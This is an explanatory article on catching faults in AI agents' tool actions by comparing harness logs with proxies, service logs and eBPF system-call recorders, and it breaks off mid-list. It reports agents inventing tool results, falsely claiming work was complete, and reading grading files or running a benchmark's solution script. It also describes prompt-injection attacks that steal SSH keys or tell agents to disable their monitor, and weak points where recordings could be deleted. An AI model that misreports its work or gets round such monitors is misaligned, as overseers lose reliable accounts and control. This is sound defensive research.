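# Detecting faults in AI agents' tool actions by comparing independent records

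## How an AI agent acts through tools, and who writes the record

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by issuing tool calls, which are requests to run a command, query a database, change a file or send a message. The model produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, sends it messages, executes its calls and returns the results. The harness normally also writes the log, so anyone who later checks whether the agent did its job is relying on a record written by part of the system being checked. One remedy is to keep additional records of the same run from other sources and look for places where the records disagree.

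*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the runtime environment that supplies orchestration, constraints and observability. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and model together. Combining them makes sense for scoring but is less useful for finding faults, because a model that requests the wrong refund and a harness that garbles a correct request need different repairs. When looking for faults, it helps to reserve the word "agent" for the model and to treat the harness as a separate part.

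### The loop

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents the usual arrangement in some detail. The central fact, in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, is that "the model never runs anything on its own". A run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools. For each tool the model receives a schema, which gives the tool's name and the arguments it accepts. The model never receives the code behind the tool.
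2. The model replies with a structured request: a tool name and a set of arguments. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
3. The harness reads the arguments out of the reply and executes the call. It may start a program on its own computer, or send a request over the network to some service.
4. The operating system or the service carries out the operation, or fails to, and returns some output.
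5. The harness puts that output into a new message and sends it to the model along with the conversation so far.
6. The model issues another call, and the cycle repeats from step 2, or it writes a final answer, which the harness shows to the user.

Something can go wrong at each handover. The model can skip a call or fill in a wrong argument, the harness can drop or alter the call, and the service can accept a request that later fails. The model's only information about the effects of its call is the text the harness returns. If that text is wrong, the final report will probably be wrong too, even though the model made no mistake.

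The loop has variants that change who can record a tool call. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a call passes from the host program through a client to a separate server, which executes the tool and returns the result. Anthropic runs some other tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. A single request from the harness can trigger several searches there before a reply comes back. The harness then only reads a list of the operations that ran and their results, and a monitor on the harness's computer would register the exchange with Anthropic but none of the searches.

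### A refund of 40 pounds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer support. A customer paid 100 pounds for an order, and one item, worth 40 pounds, arrived broken. An employee instructs the agent to refund the 40 pounds and tell the customer. The agent has one tool that creates refunds at a payments service and another that sends email.

According to *Refund and cancel payments*, a documentation page from the payments company Stripe, a program requests a partial refund by sending the payment's identifier and an amount. The amount is a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, so 40 pounds is 4000. If the request has no amount, Stripe refunds the whole payment. Stripe returns a refund object whose status may be pending, succeeded, failed, canceled or "requires action", which means Stripe still needs bank details from the customer.

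Even a refund marked "succeeded" just after the call can turn out weeks later to have failed. The customer's bank may be unable to process it, for instance because the account has closed. The money then returns to the shop's balance, which can take up to 30 days. Stripe says in one place that the customer sees a refund "in real time", depending on the card network and the bank, and further down that it takes about 5 to 10 business days.

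If all goes well, the model issues the refund call with the value 4000, the harness sends the request, and the service returns "succeeded". The model then issues the email call, the mail service accepts the message, and the agent tells the employee that it has refunded 40 pounds and informed the customer.

### Six accounts of one refund

A run like this can leave six accounts of the refund.

| Account | Writer | What it can hold |
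|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | A proxy, meaning a program that relays messages between harness and model | The tool call as the model issued it; the result as the harness returned it |
| Harness log | The harness | The steps of the run, in the harness's own version |
| Operating-system and network events | The operating system, or a monitor on the network | Programs started, files changed, a connection to the payments service |
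| Service log | The payments service | The request that arrived, its sender and amount, and the response |
| Account balance, read back afterwards | The payments service's bookkeeping | Whether 40 pounds left the shop's account |
| Final report | The agent | A sentence stating that the refund is done |

Most systems keep only some of these records, and the proxy exists only if somebody installs it. The proxy is well placed, though. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness must call the model and act on the environment, whatever it does internally, and places its own outside ledger at those two points.

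A shop can normally get no record closer to the event than the service log. Stripe's *How Workbench works* lists the fields a shop can search, including the date, the sender's IP address and the response code. According to Stripe's *Finding the ID for an API Request*, each entry shows the request and Stripe's response. Stripe's *View API request logs* explains that the log also includes refunds a person makes in Stripe's web dashboard, and the log marks them as made there. This helps when 40 pounds did leave the account but an employee, not the agent, sent it.

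The service log and the harness log can differ even if no one has tampered with either. Suppose the service creates the refund, but its response is lost on the way back to the harness. The harness log then shows a failed request, while the service log shows a successful one. If the harness tries again without marking the second request as a repeat, both refunds can go through and the customer can receive 80 pounds, because Stripe allows several refunds against one payment, up to the original amount.

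Stripe's *Balance transaction types* describes the entry Stripe creates for every movement of money into or out of the shop's balance. A checker needs to read these entries through access separate from the agent's. If the agent looks up the balance with one of its own tools, the answer arrives through the harness, and the shop only gets another line in the harness log.

The final report is the weakest of the six, and it is the one the user reads. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, on the engineering blog of the software company Salesforce, Banerjee imagines an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund, though the invoice is still open because the agent never called the refund tool. This is a false success, in which the agent reports completion but the state of the environment contradicts it. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the transcript of a run, in which an agent may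 write "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The other half of the task, telling the customer, leaves less evidence because sending an email doesn't change any balance. An email in the customer's inbox may not be from the agent, since Stripe may send its own refund notice if the shop has turned that on and the customer has a stored email address.

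### Why entries by one writer count once

A harness log of the refund might contain five lines: call received, request sent, response received, status "succeeded", step complete. Their agreement is very weak evidence that the refund went through, because one program wrote all five. A bug in that program, or a person with write access to the file, can make them all wrong together. Even the "succeeded" line is the harness's copy of the status the payments service returned, not the service's own record.

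Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories of the same month. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with valid approval. In the second, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, but leaves the third out of its log. The two logs are identical, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both histories. If that verdict is "all emails had approval", it is wrong about the second. Reading the log more carefully doesn't help, because it contains no trace of the third email. In the refund example, a harness log showing one refund is likewise compatible with either one or two refunds having been made.

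Dai and colleagues use the legal term "hearsay" for a record supported only by its writer's word. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own narrative withstands none, while a log under the provider's control withstands tampering by the agent but not by the provider.

The six accounts of the refund come from five writers, because the payments service writes both its request log and the balance. Comparing those two can still reveal a discrepancy between the service's front end and its bookkeeping, but not an error that affects both. For Zhao, trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. A proxy log stored in a folder where the agent can edit files is therefore not independent, even though the agent didn't write it. An independent record is one that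 neither the agent nor its harness wrote or can alter.

In Zhao's worked case, the records for one email agree. The agent's log names an approval. The authorization server, which issues approvals, has its own entry for that approval, with the same recipient and attachment. The mail gateway logged the delivery, along with a fingerprint of the attachment that the gateway computed itself. Such agreement is unlikely to happen by accident, because each system recorded the event independently.

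### Faults, residuals and isolation

A fault occurs when some part of the run, whether the model, the harness, a tool, the network, the service or one of the records, does not do what it should. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, use the wider term "anomaly" for any event before, during or after execution that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. They stress that a task can run to its end and still have failed.

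A silent fault produces no error message, so the run looks normal. In the refund example, the model might pass 40 when the service, which takes amounts in pence, expects 4000. The service would then refund 40 pence and return "succeeded" because the request was valid, and the agent would report a refund of 40 pounds.

A cross-check is a relation that should hold between two records, or between a record and the state of a system, if nothing went wrong. Here, the amount in the agent's report should equal the amount that left the shop's balance. The residual is the measured departure from that relation. In the case of the 40 pence, it is 40.00 minus 0.40, or 39.60 pounds. With no fault, the residual should be zero apart from noise, which occurs even in this simple case. Other sales change the shop's total balance in the same minute, so it is better for a checker to look up the entry for this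 refund. A card refund can also stay pending while the shop's balance is too low to cover it, and a checker that looks too early will find a residual of 40 pounds even though nothing is wrong.

A residual of 39.60 pounds is enough for detection, which establishes that something failed. Isolation, which establishes which part failed, takes more comparisons. If the proxy's copy of the tool call, the harness log and the service log all contain the value 40, the request travelled unchanged and the error was already there when the model issued the call. If the proxy has 4000 and the service log has 40, something between the model and the service altered the value, and the harness is the first place to look. Isolation doesn't explain why the part failed. The model may have sent 40 because whoever wrote the tool's schema forgot to specify that amounts are in pence.

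### What ordinary observability collects

Developers who run agents already collect a good deal of data about them, a practice called observability. The basic unit of this data is the span. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products share, defines a span as a single unit of work or operation, stored with its name, timing and other attributes. Spans can contain other spans, and the tree of spans for one request is called a trace. A trace of the refund would have a root span for the whole request, with spans for three model calls and two tool calls under it. Dashboards chart how long calls take, how often they return errors and what they cost across many traces.

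*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers produce these records. Most developers use wrappers, callbacks and similar code inside the agent's runtime to record each call as it happens. The logs commonly include inputs, outputs and the context of the run, and less often the model's stated reasoning or the permissions behind an action. Some harness software has built-in tracing. For example, Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* (2026) describes how the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, captures model outputs, tool calls, guardrails and handoffs between agents.

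All of this helps with debugging, and most of it comes from inside the harness. A wrapper around the refund tool receives the arguments passed to the tool and the value the tool returns. When the harness skips the call, the wrapper doesn't run and no span appears. A dashboard would show the refund of 40 pence as two successful tool calls at normal speed.

A trace can have more than one writer. OpenTelemetry can combine spans from different programs into one trace if the programs pass along the trace's identifier, so a company that runs its own payment system could have that system's spans next to the harness's. An outside payments company keeps its own log, which someone has to fetch and match to the trace.

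A smaller group of tools in the survey by Wang and colleagues records activity from outside the harness, at a gateway, at the tool interface or in the operating system. These tools can capture activity that the harness never logged, but they record less context. For example, a network monitor may record a connection to the payments service at 10:02 but not which customer, instruction or step it belonged to. The harness trace has that context, but only a few of the logging systems in the survey combine both kinds of record.

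## Which tool faults go unnoticed, and how often

The refund of 40 pence went through without an error message, and the harness's trace showed a normal run. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents miss faults like this. Most used fault injection, in which the experimenter deliberately breaks a tool and records what the agent does next. Others compared agents' closing reports with what had happened in the run. Together, the studies cover five kinds of fault.

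| Fault | In the refund example | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The payments service rejects the request or doesn't answer in time | An error message |
| Wrong data returned as valid | The order lookup gives the price of the broken item as 30 pounds when it was 40 | A normal result |
| Partial effect | The refund goes through, but the response gets lost on the way back | A timeout, although the money has moved |
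| Call never made | The agent reports a refund, but no refund call ever ran | Nothing |
| True action, overstated | The refund is pending, and the agent tells the customer that the money has arrived | A true result that covers less than the report claims |

### Error messages and plausible wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose simulated environments (a file system, a trading account, travel booking and others) run as ordinary Python programs. A layer between the agent and these programs broke one call per run. Three of the four fault types produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the layer altered the returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.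 All later calls worked normally.

The six models were two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, one that reasons at length before it answers and one that doesn't. They date from late 2024 to late 2025. The results cover 1,694 of the 1,920 runs, because in the rest the agent never made the call that was due to fail. A judge model read the tool's result and the agent's next message, then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told whether the run contained a fault.

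Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message and in 58.8% of those with a corrupted value. The reporting rates for the three kinds of error message were within a percentage point of one another, although the errors call for different responses. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded, so some of the reports in the corrupted-value runs probably had nothing to do with the corruption. On the other hand, an agent that noticed the wrong value but wrote nothing about it counts as a miss.

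*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper split. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, was forced to call a tool that never returned a usable value. When the response carried an error status, the model gave no dishonest answers under a typical deployment prompt. When the status was "ok" but a redaction mark replaced the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, meaning that the model either stated a value anyway or invented a policy against answering. The rate was 23.3% for garbled values and 3.5% for cut-off responses.

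Prompting models to check tool results helped in only one of the two studies. Kraishan told two of the models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and detection of corrupted values barely changed (60.6% before, 59.6% after). Sethi and colleagues required a line stating whether the retrieval had worked, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% across all their failure types. The results probably differ because most of the failed responses in Sethi and colleagues' study were visibly unusable, while the corrupted numbers in Kraishan's Berkeley tasks were plausible, and a required status line can't help much if nothing in the response looks wrong.

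*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) gives a finer breakdown. The software records a clean run, then replays it with one tool response changed. It comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and was tried on four models from 2024 to 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 105 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash 96 (in each of two harnesses), GPT-4.1 mini 89 and Llama 3.3 70B 77. Average passes per fault type ranged from 8.6 to 10 out of ten for errors such as timeouts and refused permissions, but from 4.2 to 5.2 for stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Even malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs caused fewer failures than these data faults.

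In one scenario, the task is to find the current population of India, and the altered response gives the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with its year. Llama and both Gemini setups reported this figure as current. The other two models gave about 1.43 billion for 2024. Truncated data can mislead in the same way. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that added up half the rows of a table and reported the sum as total revenue.

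Retrying a failed call is the standard remedy, but it fixes only some of these faults. With automatic retries, Llama passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three. On stale data, its passes fell from four to three, because a retry returns the same outdated figure. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise treating their finding about bad data as a hypothesis, but it fits well with the other results.

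### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

Kraishan also checked whether agents still completed their tasks. A run counted as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a separate fault-free run by the same model. This is a strict test, because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Recovery fell to 39.9% when a tool disappeared. It was between 59% and 61% with the other three faults, which is within the ordinary variation between runs.

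Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of the runs where they didn't. This comparison is a little misleading, because corrupted values are harder to notice than a missing tool but easier to recover from. Within a single fault type, agents that noticed the fault were more likely to recover (an odds ratio of 1.51). When Kraishan also held the model fixed, the odds ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant. Reasoning versions of the models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about as often.

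The 60.4% recovery rate after a corrupted value is also less reassuring than it looks, because the corruption changed what the agent read but not the environment. An agent can therefore give the user a wrong number while leaving every file and booking correct, and a check of the final state would pass that run.

Because of the same design, the experiment's faults never leave the environment half-changed, so it has no figures for partial effects. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) simulates several of these effects, including timeouts after the request has been sent and changes that become visible late. In such cases the agent can notice the error message and still do harm by retrying, as with the doubled refund.

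### Calls that never ran

An agent can also invent the result of a tool call that never ran. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested for this in 13 older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), using simulated tools such as a calendar and a weather service. The share of runs with an invented result was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small model built on Llama 3.1. These figures are lower bounds because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

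The harness caused many of the missing tool results. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model got no tool result, the model had written a tool call and a final answer together. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run without executing the call. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native function-calling interface. A user who reads "your appointment is booked" can't tell whether the model skipped the call or the harness dropped it.

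Gurram also altered calls on their way to the tool, as a faulty harness might. The test software replaced one argument in the model's first call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs whose altered run had no rejected calls, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice that the result was about the wrong city and repeat the call.

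These figures come from a scoring program that compares the executed calls with the user's request and recomputes what the tools should have returned. The overall increase was 2.5 points when three judge models instead compared each answer with the benchmark's reference text. The reference texts only described the task, so an answer with an invented temperature could match them. A cruder test, which looked for words from the reference text, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a score of 63.4% on a set of runs, while the program scored the same runs as 5.6% correct. Gurram withdrew several claims from earlier versions of the paper after changing the scoring method. The error rates still depend on an unusual harness, which also hid the tools' parameter lists from the models.

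Newer models in commercial harnesses also claim to have done work they skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and planted defects in some of the files. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, all from 2026. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even under a lenient measure that counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result.

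In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Smyth and colleagues made the five review tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behavior, so the rates shouldn't be applied to everyday work.

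### Real work, overstated

Reports that describe real work are harder to doubt. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with the tool records that preceded them. The reports came from conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects, in a dataset released in April 2026. In 162 reports (37.24%), the records contradicted or didn't support at least one claim.

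They then examined such claims in cases where a user had objected and the agent had then admitted the error. Of 339 claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. Another agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check showed an older version and the new build hadn't started. A third tested a plugin against a mock client and told the user it would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try.

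In each of these cases, the log contains a true entry that seems to support the report. The push and the health check both succeeded, so a checker that only looks for successful calls would accept all of the reports.

This collection probably underrepresents subtle errors because it depends on users who objected and agents who conceded. Resolving a disputed claim took 4.3 further user turns on average, and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time.

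Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report claim by claim against the earlier tool records. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, those figures were 59.7% and 78.8%. The test excluded claims that the available records couldn't settle, so the results apply where the agent's own records already contain the answer. The detector would be of little use with a harness log that drops calls.

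### False success, and why model judges miss it

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts how often agents claim success on tasks that have failed as a whole. Its main source is tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company and uses a program to check the final state of the environment. It supplied 9,876 runs by eight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agent's last message claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (35.6%), or about 6% of all runs.

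The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to infer that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. The share also varied by setting, from 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks to only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. That check may explain the lower share, but Advani leaves the cause open, and telecom is the only setting of its type in the benchmark, with just 15 false successes.

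A much higher figure comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, where agents entered the status "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). Advani counted only runs in which the agent had entered an explicit status in a database, and only from two agent designs that sometimes enter "fail". The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Advani tested whether another model could detect false successes by reading the transcript, using five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several prompts. Each judge was scored by AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the list of calls and had to tell false successes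 from honestly reported failures. The best judge scored 0.54.

The judges relied largely on tone. Regardless of the actual outcome, the three judges tested scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" than when it contained an admission of failure. On AppWorld, where runs had no closing message, long and complicated sequences of calls seem to have had a similar effect.

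Simple text classifiers did better. Advani trained them on counts of words and word pairs in earlier runs with known outcomes. On tasks that weren't in the training data, they scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, where they used the sequence of calls. If reviewers can check a tenth of all runs, the tau2-bench classifier finds 72% of the false successes, while the best judge finds 13%. About half of the runs the classifier flags are false alarms.

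This kind of classifier learns how false success usually looks in one setting, but doesn't verify any claims. Its score dropped to about 0.69 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped. The AppWorld classifier had more reliable evidence, since a typical false success there consists of calls that read data and never change any. FaithDetector's better results may be partly due to a newer model, but it also had to find a record for each claim before accepting it.

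### What the agent's account lacks

In the experiments, the researchers could check the agent's account against independent information. Kraishan had planted the faults, Gurram could recompute what the tools should have returned, and Advani had the benchmarks' checks. Someone who runs an agent in production has to get this information from other records, and the right record depends on the fault.

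A complete list of executed calls is enough to detect a call that never ran. Smyth and colleagues identified the unopened files using only the transcripts. If the harness may have dropped or changed the call, a detector needs the proxy's copy and the service log, where the swap of London for Manchester would appear as a mismatch.

Those two records can agree perfectly even when the data is stale or corrupted, because the request was correct. To catch this, a detector needs the date of the data or a second reading from the original source. To catch partial effects and overstated success, it has to look up the current state of the specific refund, pull request or running software version in the report. The agent often never checked that state, so its transcript won't contain it.

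## Recording an agent from outside, at the operating system and the network

Agents often act by running a shell command, which may start a script that takes many more actions. The harness logs the command, its output and its exit status, a number that indicates whether the program ended normally. It doesn't log what the script did, because the script runs as a separate program and its actions never pass through the harness.

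*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that checks citations using written instructions and helper scripts. An attacker has added an instruction to run a script, `sync_cache.sh`, before reporting. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then checks the citations as expected. The agent's log shows one tool call with exit status 0, while the operating system's log shows that the script opened the key file and connected to the attacker's server.

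Harmless runs have the same gap. In one run of the citation task, the agent looked up seven titles with a few lines of code. The harness logged this as one action, but the code made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications.

An operating-system record can also show that a reported call never ran. If an agent reports that it ran the tests but no test program started on the machine, the report is false, whatever the harness log contains. Dai and colleagues used a system-call trace to get the real result of a test that the harness had reported as passed.

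### System calls and eBPF

An ordinary program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data over a network. *syscalls(2)*, a page of the Linux manual, lists hundreds of these calls, but a few cover most of the actions worth recording here. `execve` starts a program, `openat` opens a file, `connect` opens a network connection, and `fork` creates a new process, which is a running program. Every process has a parent, so a recorder can trace a script back through the shell that ran it to the harness.

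The recorders in this section rely largely on eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's code. As *eBPF Documentation* explains, each program attaches to a point in the code, called a hook, and runs whenever execution reaches it. A program attached to the `openat` system call can copy the file name each time a process opens a file. A kernel probe (kprobe) can attach almost anywhere in the kernel, and a user probe (uprobe) almost anywhere in an application.

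Before the kernel accepts such a program, a verifier checks that it will always finish, that it never accesses memory out of bounds, and that its size and complexity stay within limits. These checks protect the machine from a faulty program, but they don't establish that the program records the right things. The programs keep their data in tables called maps, which an ordinary program outside the kernel can read and save.

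Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights, so an agent that runs as an ordinary user can't remove the probes. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested a related attack on their monitor, Argus. They hid instructions in material that agents read, telling them to find and shut down the monitoring program. All 15 attack scenarios failed with all four models because the monitor ran under a separate user account. Both protections depend on the agent not having administrator rights.

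### Linking a model's request to its effects

The harness log and the system log each lack what the other has. If a hidden instruction on a web page leads an agent to plant a backdoor, the harness log may show a successful "execute script" call and the system log a shell writing to a file. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine the two views by recording both the model traffic and the system events from outside the harness. Their software works in five steps:

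1. It copies the model traffic. The harness encrypts its messages to the model's provider, but first it passes the readable text to an encryption library, through a function called `SSL_write`. Replies come back in readable form through `SSL_read`. Uprobes on these two functions copy the text without any change to the harness.
2. It records kernel events, including programs started, files opened and connections made.
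3. It filters the events inside the kernel, keeping only those from the agent's process and its descendants.
4. It links events to model responses using three clues. One is process lineage. Another is timing: an event counts as related if it falls within a short window after a response, between 100 and 500 milliseconds. The third is argument matching, where a file name, web address or command from the response reappears in a system call.
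5. It sends the linked trace to a second language model, which acts as a security analyst and returns a written assessment with a confidence score.

In the refund example, the model's response would contain the refund call, and if the harness connected to the payments service a fraction of a second later, the call probably caused that connection.

The evidence that this detects faults consists of three case studies. In the first, an agent building a program followed a link to a page with a hidden instruction and sent the system's password file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and the model recognized the loop. In the third, AgentSight recorded six agents on one software project waiting for one another's locked files.

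The case studies show that the method can work, but they give no rate of missed faults or false alarms. The final judgment also comes from a language model, and Advani's judges did poorly at finding false successes in transcripts. A judge that sees system events has better evidence than Advani's had, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how much this helps.

The documentation for a later public version of AgentSight, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, describes some practical problems. Some agents, such as Claude Code, have the encryption library built into their own program file, so the tool has to find it there before it can attach a probe. The tool can't trace the code editor Cursor with eBPF, so it reads the session files Cursor saves instead. Without administrator rights, its live view also relies on agents' session files, along with snapshots of running processes. In these cases,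 comparing the tool's output with the agent's log may not be an independent check, because both may come from the same file.

Storage is another weak point. By default, the tool saves recordings in the current directory, which may well be where the agent is working. On Linux, a user who can write to a directory can usually delete the files in it, even those owned by the administrator, so the agent may be able to delete the recordings. The recordings can also contain prompts, responses and message headers, so eunomia-bpf advises users to treat them as sensitive.

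### Comparing runs and checking rules

AgentSpy does not use language models in its analysis. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine that starts from the same disk image every time. Linux's audit system records the system calls of the agent and every process it starts, and the network monitor Zeek helps match addresses to host names. Recording starts after the machine has been set up and stops before the results are copied out, so the record covers only the agent's run.

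Bühler and colleagues then check two kinds of requirement. An obligation is something a run should do, such as using the guidance developers supplied with the task. The software can confirm a failure only after the run ends, and it reports the result as a score. A prohibition is something a run must never do, such as reading a private key. A single system call is enough to violate it, so the software can raise an alert for that call.

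For the obligations, AgentSpy reduces each run to a star graph. The run is at the center, and each command, file and host it used is a point around it, with a count of its uses. The graph leaves out the order of events and the process responsible for each, which makes runs easier to compare.

The comparison uses proportions. If *p_a(r)* is the share of resource *r* among all resources of its type in run *a*, the similarity of runs *a* and *b* for that type is:

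sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*p_a(r)*, *p_b(r)*) / Σ max(*p_a(r)*, *p_b(r)*)

The sums run over all resources of that type in either run. Suppose one run contacts Crossref 10 times and another database, OpenAlex, twice, while a second run contacts Crossref 20 times and OpenAlex 4 times. The proportions are the same, so the similarity is 1. A third run that divides its connections equally between the two databases would score 0.5 against either of the first two runs. AgentSpy averages the scores for commands, files and hosts.

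Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models from 2026. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. The test was fairly easy because the other task was the one with the most different guidance. A single extra upload in an otherwise normal run would change the graph much less than switching to that task would.

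The measure did pick out an unusual run of the citation task. Two of the three runs had a command similarity of 0.67 with each other, while the third scored 0.36 against each of them. In the third run, the agent searched Bing and DuckDuckGo after its Crossref searches gave no clear match. All three runs passed the task's tests.

All three runs passed in 88 combinations of task and model. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on these and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them (18.2%). In eight cases, the agent had contacted an irrelevant service. In six, all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it had read the test files used to grade it. In 15 of the 88 combinations, some of them among those 16, the agent had reached the result without the supplied guidance, and in two of those it had run the benchmark's own solution script. A check of the final state would have accepted all these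 runs.

The label "unrelated" is partly a matter of judgment. The DuckDuckGo search counted as unrelated, although the agent was using it to look for the citations. The two researchers agreed on nearly every case, but when an agent's purpose was unclear, they had to consult its own log.

For the prohibitions, AgentSpy uses Falco, an existing security monitor, with rules about secrets, changes outside the agent's workspace, untrusted programs and unknown hosts. The test used one attack from each of five categories. Each had five runs with a malicious instruction and five without it, 50 runs in total. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of them. It caught every attack in four categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service and malware. It raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs, but a sample of that size is compatible with a false-alarm rate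 of up to about 9%.

All four misses came from the fifth category, backdoors. The script added a malicious destination to the settings of Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. That change was inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to write. It would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that destination.

### Following causes through files

Some actions take effect long after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who persuades an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler starts the script, which gives the attacker remote access to the machine. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent's process, and AgentSight's time window closed long before the script ran, so neither process ancestry nor timing connects the attack to the agent.

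AgentLoupe deals with this by labeling what the agent touches. When it detects a new prompt in the model traffic, it labels the sending process with a number, which child processes inherit. When a labeled process writes to a file, the file receives the label, and any process that later opens or executes the file receives it too. Network connections can carry labels in a similar way. The scheduled script therefore still has the number of the exchange that created it.

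Labels like these can spread until almost everything on the machine has one. To limit this, each independent prompt starts a new label, even if the agent has just read a labeled file. The software stores a pointer between the old label and the new one, so an investigator can still follow the connection.

Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the scheduled attack, AgentLoupe connected the later network activity to the original request. In the other, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file's label. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both links, but they didn't run the two tools side by side on these attacks. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones.

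Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use a simpler mark that doesn't depend on model traffic. Each process or file is either connected with the agent (1) or not (0). The mark spreads according to four rules:

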